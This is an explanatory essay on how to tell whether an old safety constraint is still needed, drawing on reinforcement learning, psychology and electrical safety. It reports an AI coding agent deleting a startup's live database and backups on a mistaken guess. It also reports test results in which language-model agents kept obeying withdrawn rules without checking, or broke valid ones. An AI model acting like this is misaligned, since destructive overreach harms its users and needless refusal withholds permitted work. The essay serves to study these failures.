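# How to check whether an old hazard still exists without causing the harm

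## What makes a safety constraint out of date

A safety constraint is a rule that keeps a person or machine out of certain situations, or forbids certain actions, because of some danger. A company may write one after an accident, or a machine may learn one from a bad experience, and the rule often stays in force after the spill dries up or an engineer replaces the faulty part. The constraint is out of date once the danger has gone, or has weakened so much that following the rule no longer prevents any harm. The most direct test is to do the forbidden thing, but if the danger is still there, this can cause the accident the rule is meant to prevent.

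People have always had this problem with their own rules. It now also affects reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded, and software agents that run on language models, which keep notes from one task to the next and may act on them long afterwards.

### Hazard, harm and constraint

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Oil on a ramp is a hazard, and the damage to a robot that slips on it and falls is harm. The oil can stay there for a year without causing harm if the ramp goes unused, because harm also requires exposure to the hazard.

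A safety constraint reduces exposure to a hazard without removing the hazard. For example, a speed limit on an oily ramp makes a skid less likely but leaves the oil there. Mopping the ramp would remove the hazard, and ISO/IEC rank such measures first, ahead of guards and instructions to users.

Crossing a constraint means doing what it forbids. A probe is any action taken to learn whether the hazard is still there. Some probes cross the constraint, such as driving up the ramp at full speed, and some don't, such as wiping the ramp with a white cloth.

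Two invented examples show what is at stake.

A warehouse robot drove up a ramp at 1.5 metres per second, hit a patch of oil and skidded. In the forty weeks since, its control software has limited it to 0.5 m/s on that ramp, but traffic may have worn the oil away by now.

A software agent that looks after a company's records once ran a command to clear out archived data. The command also deleted live records, because live and archived data shared storage, so the company forbade the agent to use it. Engineers may since have given the archive its own storage, which would make the command harmless.

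Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a real incident that closely resembles the clean-up command. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, with one call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy.

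### How reinforcement learning writes a constraint down

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the robot's controller. At each step it finds itself in a state (its position, speed and load, say), takes an action (a new wheel speed) and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the work goes well. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. To bring in safety, researchers usually add a second number, the cost, and put a ceiling on it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, which *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) gives in this form:

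$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le b_c$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) gives earlier steps more weight than later ones, and $b_c$ is the cost limit. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose average total cost stays within the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a single run may exceed it. Researchers call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint allows no violations.

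Nothing in the formula refers to a hazard. The hazard is in the environment, in the probability that a fast wheel on that ramp ends in a skid, whereas the designer chooses the cost. If the ramp's designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step above 0.5 m/s, the cost of those steps stays the same after the last of the oil has gone. If the designer assigns the cost to skids instead, it falls to zero on a dry ramp, but the agent discovers this only by driving fast. So a cost on crossing a limit goes out of date whenever the environment changes and the cost function doesn't, while a cost on harm stays up to date but requires some harm to occur.

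### Gone, weakened, moved, or never there

A constraint can lose its point in four ways, and they call for different repairs.

The hazard may be gone, for example because the ramp is now dry or the archive now has its own storage. In that case, it is right to drop the rule.

The hazard may have weakened. Perhaps a thin film of oil remains, so that the robot keeps its grip at 1.0 m/s but loses it at 1.5. The speed limit should then be raised but not removed. The hazard in the Railway case also weakened. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the provider's own account, explains that deletions through Railway's programming interface used to take effect at once, while deletions from its web dashboard could be cancelled within 48 hours. Railway recovered the customer's data and gave the interface the same delay, which it announced on 1 May (Railway, 2026). If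 PocketOS had responded to the accident by forbidding its agents ever to delete a volume, within about a week that rule would have guarded against a much smaller danger. The danger would still have been real, because a team that noticed the loss on the third day would have been too late to cancel the deletion. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

A safety constraint can be out of date because the hazard has moved. For example, a robot may have a speed limit on a ramp because a machine there dripped oil, but the machine now stands by the loading bay. The limit on the ramp is now useless, and the loading bay has no limit even though it needs one. This case is dangerous because a test on the ramp finds no oil, which may encourage the operators to let the robot go fast everywhere.

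A constraint can also be out of date because the hazard never existed. Perhaps the robot skidded because of a worn wheel, and somebody blamed the floor. Dropping the ramp rule then doesn't make the robot less safe, but the worn wheel remains a hazard on all other slopes. Old evidence is also more useful when the hazard never existed. Observations from week 10 are misleading if the oil wore off in week 30, but if there was never any oil, they are as good as recent ones.

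Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, built tests for language-model agents around two of these cases. In one scenario, a company's notes prohibit a discount because it seemed to drive customers away, but the prohibition is withdrawn after a corrected measurement shows that the hazard never existed. In the other, the notes rule out a cheap supplier because its deliveries were unreliable, and the ban is lifted after two more quarters of delivery data. This looks more like a hazard that went away.

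How quickly the change happens also matters. Oil wears off gradually, so last week's reading is still nearly right this week, and a series of readings shows a trend. A storage migration can make every earlier observation out of date overnight. But somebody usually carried out a sudden change and may have left a record, which helps when checking.

Hazards can also be graded or all-or-nothing. A slippery ramp is graded because the wheels slip more at higher speeds and on thicker oil, and they can slip slightly at 0.7 m/s before they skid at 1.5 m/s. The clean-up command is all-or-nothing for any one record, which it either deletes or leaves alone. Either kind of hazard can change suddenly or gradually. A cleaner might scrub the ramp in one morning, which is a sudden change in a graded hazard. Engineers might move live records out of the shared storage one table at a time over several months,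 and the command could still destroy something until the last table had moved.

### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides about an old constraint can keep a useless one or drop one that is still needed.

Keeping a useless constraint usually causes a small loss again and again. If the ramp is 15 metres long, the robot takes 30 seconds to climb it at 0.5 m/s and would take 10 at 1.5 m/s. With 50 trips a day, five days a week, the lost 20 seconds add up to about 56 hours over the 40 weeks. This is easy to miss because the loss on each trip is small and no alarm goes off. Dropping a needed constraint does no harm on most days and then serious harm all at once, such as a wrecked robot or an injured worker who had no say in the decision. Restoring the speed limit afterwards doesn't undo the injury.

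This is why cautious people tend to keep old rules, and they are often right. But a constraint can also do damage. An agent that is never allowed to delete archived data will eventually fill the disk, and a full disk can stop the live database too. Which harm is greater depends on the case, and a sensible decision also has to account for the probability that the hazard still exists.

Nakayashiki measured both errors in language-model agents. In the main run, six models each inherited six one-line notes and could open the source records behind two of them before deciding. When a newer record had withdrawn the constraint, the agents still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes (77.3%). When the constraint was valid but the experimenter had deleted it from the notes, they violated it in 32 of 150. These rates should not be expected in ordinary use, because Nakayashiki designed the situation to make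 the prohibited action tempting. Nakayashiki also makes no claim about how common stale notes are.

The first figure arose because the agents rarely checked. They opened the constraint's source record in 20.1% of episodes, compared with 66.9% when the constraint was removed from the same note. When they opened the record and found the withdrawal, all 32 decisions followed the newer record. The check was available, harmless and effective, but the agents used their two look-ups on other notes. A better habit of checking would fix most of this failure of attention. The ramp is a harder case because no archive holds a record stating that the oil has worn off.

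### What research on changing environments has measured

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning assume that the environment stays fixed. A separate field, continual reinforcement learning, studies agents that face a sequence of changing tasks. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses earlier skills while learning new ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) combines the two fields. It assumes that changes are abrupt, that the agent knows when one occurs, and that the safety constraints are soft.

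They built three simulated benchmarks. In the first, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 3.2096 m/s. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back. The second does the same to a four-legged "ant", with a limit of 2.6222 m/s, and removes its two front or two back legs. In the third, a robotic arm repeatedly turns off a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with a coffee mug standing in its way. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

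The table gives averages on HalfCheetah for five of the eight training methods the paper compares. Forgetting is the share of learned reward that an agent has lost when it returns to a task.

| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard method, ignores cost) | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO (limits cost) | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID (limits cost) | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
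| PPO+EWC (protects old skills) | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC (does both) | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parts of the neural network that mattered for earlier tasks. The paper proposes Safe EWC, which also subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to preserve both safety and earlier skills. The HalfCheetah results support this less firmly, since CPPO-PID cut the safety cost by more than 90% and forgot no more than PPO+EWC did. Coursey and colleagues also note that CPPO-PID retained knowledge well in that test. The arm results support their conclusion better. Safe EWC kept the mug fairly steady but completed only 14% of its tasks, while CPO completed 85% but had nearly three times the cost. The costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the exact ranking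 means little. The changes in CPO's cost are more telling. It jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed.

These benchmarks measure whether an agent retains a constraint. They can't test whether the constraint is still needed, because the safety rule never changes. An agent that kept to its speed limit forever would get full marks for safety. The paper's formal definition gives each task its own cost function and limit, which allows the rule to change between tasks, but the experiments never change it.

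The speed limits are not based on a hazard in any case. They come from the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which adds the cost whenever a robot exceeds its limit, whether or not it falls over. According to the suite's *Safe Velocity* documentation, each limit is half the top speed that a PPO agent reached after a million training steps. A robot with a missing leg would probably become unsteady at a lower speed than an intact one, yet both have the same limit.

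The problem is also much easier if the agent is assumed to know when things change. *CRAFT* (2026) tested a robot agent's memory after unannounced rule changes, and the agent kept relying on entries from before the change. A procedure for discounting stale entries raised the agent's score from 0.351 to 0.378, about 5% of the way to the 0.883 scored by an idealised comparison.

Even when a change is announced, an agent may not realise that it makes a constraint out of date. The engineers who separate the storage will probably write a note about storage that doesn't mention the clean-up command, so the agent has to work out that its old prohibition depended on the old layout. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an earlier memory, most of them about everyday matters in a user's life. The models struggled to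 recognise when a change in one thing should invalidate what they remembered about another.

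## Why a constraint cannot be rechecked by obeying it or by testing freely

The warehouse robot has climbed its ramp about 10,000 times in the forty weeks since it skidded, always at 0.5 m/s, and its operators still don't know whether 1.5 m/s would be safe. Another slow climb won't settle the question, and a fast one might wreck the robot. Written out in full, the dilemma has four premises:

1. Obeying the constraint yields no direct evidence about the hazard.
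2. Only crossing the constraint would yield that evidence.
3. If the hazard is still there, crossing exposes someone or something to the harm.
4. That exposure is unacceptable.

The agent can therefore never safely find out whether the hazard has gone. It can't solve this problem by crossing only when the hazard is absent, because it would already need to know whether the hazard was absent.

Direct evidence is what an agent observes when somebody does the forbidden thing. For example, the robot takes the ramp at 1.5 m/s and either skids or doesn't. Premises 1 and 2 are then true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because indirect evidence might be good enough. If someone wipes the ramp with a white cloth and the cloth stays clean, the operators have learned a good deal without driving the robot fast. The argument needs a stronger premise 2, that no evidence obtained without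 breaking the constraint is good enough to act on, and this is true of only some hazards.

Premise 4 is a strict value judgement. It rules out every exposure, however unlikely or slight the harm. Most people would accept it for a test that might kill a bystander, but not for one that might dent a wheel.

Each way round the dilemma denies one of these premises.

| Method | Premise it denies | How, on the ramp |
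|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered without crossing | Only crossing yields the evidence (2) | A cloth or a friction sensor can detect oil |
| Simulation and digital twins | Only crossing yields the evidence (2) | A model of the ramp can predict how the wheels behave at 1.5 m/s |
| Learning from other agents | Only crossing yields the evidence (2), as far as this agent is concerned | Another robot may already have driven up fast |
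| Small steps | Crossing exposes someone to the harm (3) | At 0.6 m/s a slip may be too small to do damage |
| Shields | Crossing exposes someone to the harm (3) | A separate component brakes before a slip becomes a skid |
| Human supervision | Crossing exposes someone to the harm (3) | A person stands by and stops the trial |
| Weighing a test against its risk | The exposure is unacceptable (4) | A small chance of a dented wheel may cost less than years of slow climbing |

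None of these methods conflicts with premise 1. The premise affects what a learner believes more than it seems to, though it sounds almost too obvious to need support.

### The hot stove effect

Someone who burns a hand on a stove and never touches it again won't notice when the stove has gone cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect. Because learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, they discover when they have overrated an option but not when they have underrated it. The paper showed that this is enough to turn learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no dislike of risk.

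The effect can occur even when learners only try a disappointing option less often, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell works through an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024). The option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two payoffs is above zero, or only once more if it isn't. The learner then takes the plain average of all twelve or all three payoffs.

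If a learner's first two payoffs average +1 and it then receives ten more that are worth zero on average, its final estimate is about 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two payoffs average −1 and the learner receives only one more, also worth zero on average, its final estimate is about −2/3. The later payoffs remove most of the error caused by early good luck but only about a third of the error caused by early bad luck.

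The same calculation works for the whole population of learners. The average of two payoffs lies 0.564 away from zero on average, above it for half of the learners and below it for the other half. The later payoffs shrink the high starts to a sixth of their size and the low starts to two thirds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.564\times\tfrac{1}{6}\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.564\times\tfrac{2}{3}\;=\;0.047-0.188\;=\;-0.141$$

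So the average learner estimates −0.141 for an option that is truly worth 0. Denrell also reports that 58.7% of the learners end up below zero. (An exact calculation gives 58.5%.) When the dividing line between a high and a low start is zero, as here, Denrell's general formula for the bias simplifies to

$$\text{bias}=-\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\,\Big(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of first samples, $h$ and $l$ are the numbers of further samples after a high and a low start, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so options with erratic results suffer most. If $h$ equals $l$, the bias disappears, because every learner then gathers the same amount of evidence.

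A safety constraint is the extreme case, in which the learner stops sampling after a bad start. Setting $l=0$ in the formula increases the size of the bias, to −0.235, and leaves about 68% of learners below zero. A learner who has stopped sampling never corrects the error, which further sampling would eventually remove in Denrell's example.

In the example the option never changes, but an old hazard can disappear. The robot may have been right to rate the fast climb poorly in week 1 and wrong to do so in week 30. An agent doesn't notice such improvements on routes it avoids, though it does notice when a route it uses gets worse. If oil appeared on a ramp that the robot was using at full speed, the robot would soon find out by skidding.

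### Why better statistics do not fill the gap

A plain average gives an estimate from three payoffs the same weight as one from twelve. A Bayesian learner corrects for this. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution of how good such options usually are, and relies less on it as evidence accumulates. In Denrell's Bayesian version, the options' true values vary around zero with a variance of 1, and the learners know this. They sample by the same rule as before.

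Their beliefs now average exactly zero, which is correct. This is because any rational learner that expected the next batch of evidence to lower its estimate would already have lowered it, so the expected change is zero whether the batch contains one payoff or ten.

Yet 53.4% of these learners end up believing that their option is worth less than zero, although only half of the options are. After two payoffs, the learners split evenly into hopeful and discouraged. The hopeful learners then get ten more payoffs, while the discouraged get one. Calculating the probabilities for Denrell's case shows that 17.7% of the hopeful learners become discouraged, while 10.8% of the discouraged become hopeful. The discouraged group therefore gains 8.8 percentage points and loses 5.4, which raises its share from 50% to 53.4%. The average belief stays at zero because the positive beliefs, though fewer, lie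 further from zero. They rest on more evidence, and a Bayesian learner's estimate moves far from zero only when there is enough evidence to support it.

Denrell's claim that most learners underestimate what they are learning about is true only in the sense that most of their estimates fall below the average for all options. A Bayesian learner in this example underestimates the true value of its own option exactly half of the time, because its remaining uncertainty is symmetrical around its estimate.

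So a careful learner can track its uncertainty, but it still lacks the observations needed to reduce it. A Bayesian robot that had skidded once would rate the fast climb poorly, but the estimate would be uncertain because it rested on a single trip. If the robot's model allowed for the oil wearing off, that uncertainty would grow every week. Climbing slowly would reduce it only if oil also made the wheels slip at 0.5 m/s.

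Denrell and March found that the bias is weaker in learners that adapt slowly, adapt imprecisely or remember unreliably, because they return to rejected options more often. However, these learners also persist longer with options that really are bad. A robot that lost its record of the skid would find out sooner that the ramp was dry, but only by driving up it at 1.5 m/s, with the same risk as a deliberate test.

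### Avoidance in animals and people

In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published experiments that showed the same problem in dogs. The dogs had learned to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of an electric shock. The experimenters then kept giving the signal without the shock. The dogs kept jumping through 200 such trials, and *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review, notes that they did so long after the shock device had been turned off permanently. A dog that jumps in time feels no shock whether the device is on or off, so the jump appears to work every time. The experimenters also tried blocking the jump with a glass barrier, which forced the dogs to stay where the shock used to come. Some dogs still jumped at the signal after the glass was removed.

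*Avoidance learning* presents the experiment as evidence that animals can go on avoiding something without being afraid of it, so it leaves open what the dogs expected. Human volunteers can report their expectations, and Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, used these reports to separate the belief from the habit. They taught people that certain neutral stimuli led to an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented it. Next, they presented one of the stimuli repeatedly without any shock. The experimental group could still press the button, but the control group could not. Finally, they presented the stimulus again with the button unavailable to everyone. The control group had stopped expecting the shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear, had fallen too. The experimental group still rated a shock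 as likely and showed strong skin responses, even though the stimulus had been just as harmless for them in the previous phase.

Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, tracked the belief trial by trial in 20 people aged 17 to 21. A lamp on a screen turned blue before a shock and yellow when no shock was coming. After two shocks, a red button appeared, and clicking it cancelled the next shock. Over eight blue-lamp trials, people rated the lamp as less and less dangerous. When the experimenters removed the button, danger ratings returned to a level statistically indistinguishable from the original. People had credited the button with their safety, correctly at that stage, because anyone who failed to click had received a shock.

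People's later behavior is harder to defend. When the experimenters removed the button, they also switched off the shocks, and the fear died down after eight or twelve harmless blue lamps. They then brought the button back, still without shocks, and people started clicking again, though less than before. When the experimenters removed the button a second time, the danger ratings rose again. Taking a precaution that had no drawback had revived a belief that the evidence had already corrected.

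Some precautions make it harder than others to learn that a hazard has gone. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* notes that findings on the harm done by safety behaviours are inconsistent. Its two experiments compared precautions that ruled the threat out with precautions that only reduced it, and in both, those that ruled it out prevented people from learning that the threat had gone. Dymond (2019), in *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders*, describes a related study by Xia and colleagues in which people gave up a partly effective way of avoiding shocks sooner than a fully effective one after the shocks stopped. The same should hold for machines. Operators can learn something about the oil from a speed limit that still lets the wheels slip now and then, but not from one that prevents all slipping.

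Missing evidence doesn't explain all of this persistence. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes an anxious strain of rats that avoid shocks almost perfectly and so can't notice when the shocks stop. Some of these rats did slow down by the end of a session, which gave them the chance to notice, but they avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Other rats still seem able to learn. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, animals that had learned to avoid a shock lost their fear of the warning signal about as well as a comparison group once the shocks stopped.

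Avoidance does not always last forever. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that kept jumping to avoid shocks for many trials after the shocks had stopped. They eventually gave up, and after 270 trials they were waiting past the moment when the shock used to arrive. The accompanying model gives each jump a small penalty, so jumping is worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs that penalty. Rewards can also reduce avoidance in people. In *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, volunteers avoided less once a reward competed with avoidance, even though they still expected the shock.

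These cases don't refute premise 1, because the animals and the volunteers got their evidence by no longer avoiding the shock. If it had still been on, they would have felt it. The volunteers could reasonably take that chance because the shock was mild, which amounts to rejecting premise 4. Exposure therapy also requires anxious patients to stop avoiding what they fear and to give up their usual precautions. It works on irrational fears because the therapist already knows that the situation is safe, whereas nobody in the warehouse knows whether the hazard is gone.

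### What happens to an agent that tests everything

If an agent learns too little by obeying its constraints, it might test them from time to time. Many reinforcement learning programs do something similar, such as ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action in a small fraction ε of its steps and the action it estimates to be best in the rest. This is harmless in a video game, where a program that loses can start again.

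But suppose the robot made 1% of its trips up the ramp fast, or 100 fast climbs in the forty weeks. If the oil was still there and wrecked the robot on one fast climb in twenty, the robot would have about a 0.6% chance of surviving all 100.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about what happens to an exploring agent without that assumption.

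The theorem concerns agents with a particular guarantee, called asymptotic optimality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the average reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect from time $t$ onwards in environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$, with nearer rewards counting for more. $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

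$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability 1, for every computable environment }\nu.$$

An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Computable environments can change over time or contain traps.

The guarantee is weak in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, not from the start. A robot lying broken at the foot of the ramp is acting optimally by this definition, since its reward is zero whatever it does. Researchers already knew that agents with stronger guarantees, which count every loss since the beginning, fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues showed that agents with this weaker guarantee do too.

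The argument needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, so it never has the prospect of near-perfect rewards forever. An agent with that prospect could stop exploring, since nothing could be better. The assumption still allows occasional perfect rewards, even infinitely many, as long as they don't fill most of the period that matters to the agent.

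The central lemma of the proof is called "Try Everything". If a recognisable kind of situation keeps coming back, an agent with the guarantee will carry out every course of action that a computer program could specify, whatever its length, infinitely often in that situation.

Suppose instead that the robot arrives at the ramp infinitely often but drives up fast only 40 times and, for simplicity, that a fast climb is a single action. Now imagine a second environment, identical to the real one until the 41st fast climb, after which every reward is 1. A computer program could specify this environment, so the guarantee must hold there too. Because the robot never makes the 41st climb, it would observe the same things in both environments and act the same way. In the second environment, each arrival at the ramp puts the robot one action away from perfect rewards, so the best achievable value is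 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's value stays below 1 by some margin. This gap recurs at every arrival, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot therefore can't stop at 40 fast climbs, or at any other number. Cohen and colleagues then extend the argument step by step from single actions to longer sequences.

Suppose that some sequence of actions, started in a situation that keeps recurring, destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out that sequence infinitely often. Its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chance is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

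Under the full theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable chance of bringing it about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because they reason that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction must have lost most of its normal abilities. They add that this doesn't apply to a chess program, which never had the means. A similar theorem holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

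The theorem applies to any event, including "the robot injures a worker" or "the clean-up command deletes live records". For a single hazard, the second branch, where the event becomes impossible, may be welcome. For example, once engineers give the archive its own storage, the clean-up command can no longer delete live records, and the agent has lost nothing. An agent with the guarantee can therefore avoid the harm if the hazard disappears in time, but not if it stays. The theorem covers only the long run, so an agent might work for years before the fatal attempt.

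One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous every day. He was failing the standard of asymptotic optimality, because an agent that meets it would have had to jump more than once.

### If the guarantee is too strong

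Few engineers would want this guarantee, because the proof depends on environments in which the 41st fast climb brings perfect rewards forever. Designers of warehouse robots don't have to prepare for such environments. An agent that works with probabilities can give these possibilities very little weight and leave them untested, as the child did.

Cohen and colleagues largely agree. They note that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that lacks the guarantee, may at some point decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk, and they find this reasonable given their theorem. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The theorem is best read as a warning to researchers about what to ask for. Its proof gives no reason to think that an agent that stops testing when the risk looks too high will come to harm.

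Such an agent may instead stop too soon. If it gives up on the ramp while the oil is fresh, it will still be climbing slowly years after the oil has gone, and nothing it experiences will reveal the mistake. Without the guarantee, the agent may survive, but it may also stay wrong permanently, as in premise 1.

An agent can learn a great deal by exploring only where it is sure that nothing terrible can happen. A robot, for example, can safely try a new route between the shelves, since the worst result is a slow trip. This approach is hard to apply to an old constraint, because the agent is unsure whether the danger still exists.

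The objection doesn't affect the last step of the proof either, since that step doesn't involve imaginary environments. An agent that repeats a test indefinitely, with a fixed risk of harm each time, will sooner or later cause the harm, whatever its reason for testing. Suppose a company retests a constraint once a month, and each test has a 1% chance of causing an accident as long as the hazard remains. If it does remain, the chance of at least one accident within ten years is 70%.

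If the first test has a 1% chance of causing an accident and each later test has half the chance of the one before, the total chance stays below 2%, however many tests follow. Repeating the same fast climb doesn't lower the risk, because the oil is as slippery on the tenth attempt as on the first. To reduce the risk, the operators have to change the test, for example by lowering the speed, having someone ready to stop the robot, or finding out more about the ramp before the robot moves.

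## Evidence that can be gathered without crossing the constraint

The robot skidded because the ramp was slippery, and an inspector can measure how slippery it is while the robot stands still. Such inspections are evidence against premise 2, the claim that only breaking the constraint yields evidence good enough to act on. Operators can also reanalyse data the robot recorded while obeying the constraint, although this helps with only some constraints.

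### Inspecting the hazard

An inspection checks for the condition that leads to the harm. On the ramp, that condition is poor grip. For the clean-up command, it is live and archived records sharing storage, and the agent can look up where both are stored without running the command.

The inspector has to know why the constraint exists, so the accident report or whoever wrote the rule is a sensible place to start. If the only surviving note is "no faster than 0.5 m/s on this ramp", nobody can tell whether to measure the oil, the wheels or the number of people who walk past the bottom. A dry floor is no reason to lift a limit that protects pedestrians. In Nakayashiki's experiments, reading the record was enough by itself, since the agents that opened it and found a withdrawal always followed it. But the recorded reason can be wrong. If the report blames oil and nobody saw any, the inspector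 should check the wheels too.

The choice of instrument also matters. *Slip resistance tests*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers sled tests, which measure friction by dragging a weight across the floor. They are accurate on completely clean, dry floors, but HSE strongly advises against using them on wet or contaminated floors, where the results can be misleading. A sled could give a good reading on the ramp even if oil remained, so a good reading would be weak evidence that the oil had gone.

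For workplaces, HSE recommends a pendulum, which swings a rubber slider across the surface, and a roughness meter. *Understanding the friction measured by standardised test methodologies* (2015) compares the pendulum with a slower machine and reports that the pendulum suits wet floors better because its higher speed reproduces the worst case, but that it is likely to mislead on surfaces that give way under pressure. These methods concern people's shoes, so the warehouse would still have to work out what reading its robot's wheels need at 1.5 m/s.

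### What a clear reading is worth

Suppose the operators think there is a 30% chance the oil is still there. Their instrument gives a false alarm on 5% of clean ramps and misses the oil on 10% of oily ones. Out of 1,000 such ramps, 300 are oily, and 30 of those get a clear reading. Of the 700 clean ramps, 665 also get a clear reading. Of the 695 ramps with a clear reading, 30 are oily, or 4.3%.

In general, if $p$ is the probability of the hazard before the inspection, $m$ the share of hazards that the instrument misses and $f$ the share of false alarms, then

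$$P(\text{hazard}\mid\text{clear})=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If an instrument misses half of all hazards, a "clear" reading leaves an 18% chance that the oil is still there. A broken instrument that always reads "clear" leaves the chance at its starting value of 30%. False alarms matter much less. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20%, the 4.3% chance would rise only to 5.1%.

Repeating the reading may not help. With the instrument that misses half, a second clear reading would lower the chance that oil remains from 18% to about 10%, provided that the two misses are independent. If the instrument misses the oil because it can't reach into a groove in the floor, it will miss it again, and the chance stays at 18%. Trying a different instrument or a different spot on the ramp is then a better use of the time.

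### How electricians prove a wire is dead

Electricians face an extreme form of the ramp problem, because touching a wire would show whether it is live. Those at SLAC, an American accelerator laboratory, follow its *Zero-voltage Verification Procedure* (2026). A qualified electrician first surveys the equipment to check that the documentation is accurate. The workers then switch the equipment off, try to start it, lock the switch and discharge any stored energy. SLAC then classes the equipment as de-energised but not yet safe to work on.

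The electrician next tests for voltage, first holding the meter to a source known to be live to confirm that the meter works. The electrician then tests every exposed part and checks the meter on the live source again, in case it failed during the test. The live source must supply the same type of current, alternating or direct, as the circuit being tested.

The American workplace rule, *Selection and use of work practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), requires the before-and-after check above 600 volts. The industry standard NFPA 70E has required it from 50 volts since its 2009 edition, according to *Electrical safety*, a trade article in Reliable Plant.

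A working tester can still miss the hazard. *Fatalgram 11-07*, from the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development, describes an apprentice's death in June 2011, on her first day at a building site in Anchorage. She turned off a wall switch, held a non-contact tester near the wires of a ceiling light and, according to a co-worker, got no sign of voltage. Nobody had turned off the circuit breaker. The light shared its neutral wire, the return path for the current, with another circuit, and the current killed her when she disconnected that wire. A federal laboratory later found that the tester worked properly, and the department concluded that she hadn't used it in a way that could detect this kind of voltage. A connected neutral stays close to earth voltage even while it carries current, so there may have been little for the tester to detect until she separated the wires.

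Checking that tester on a live source wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the tester was working. To cover this case, the federal rule also requires a search for voltage that feeds back from other circuits. The inspector needs a list of the ways the hazard could be present and a test that would detect each one.

The same precautions apply to the ramp and the command. To test a friction meter, the operators can spread a thin film of the same oil on a spare panel of the same flooring and measure the panel before and after they measure the ramp. Engineers can set up a dummy archive that shares storage with dummy live records and see whether the agent's look-up reports the shared storage. They should also list what else the command might destroy. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the live database, so an agent that checked only for live records could find none and still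 delete the backups.

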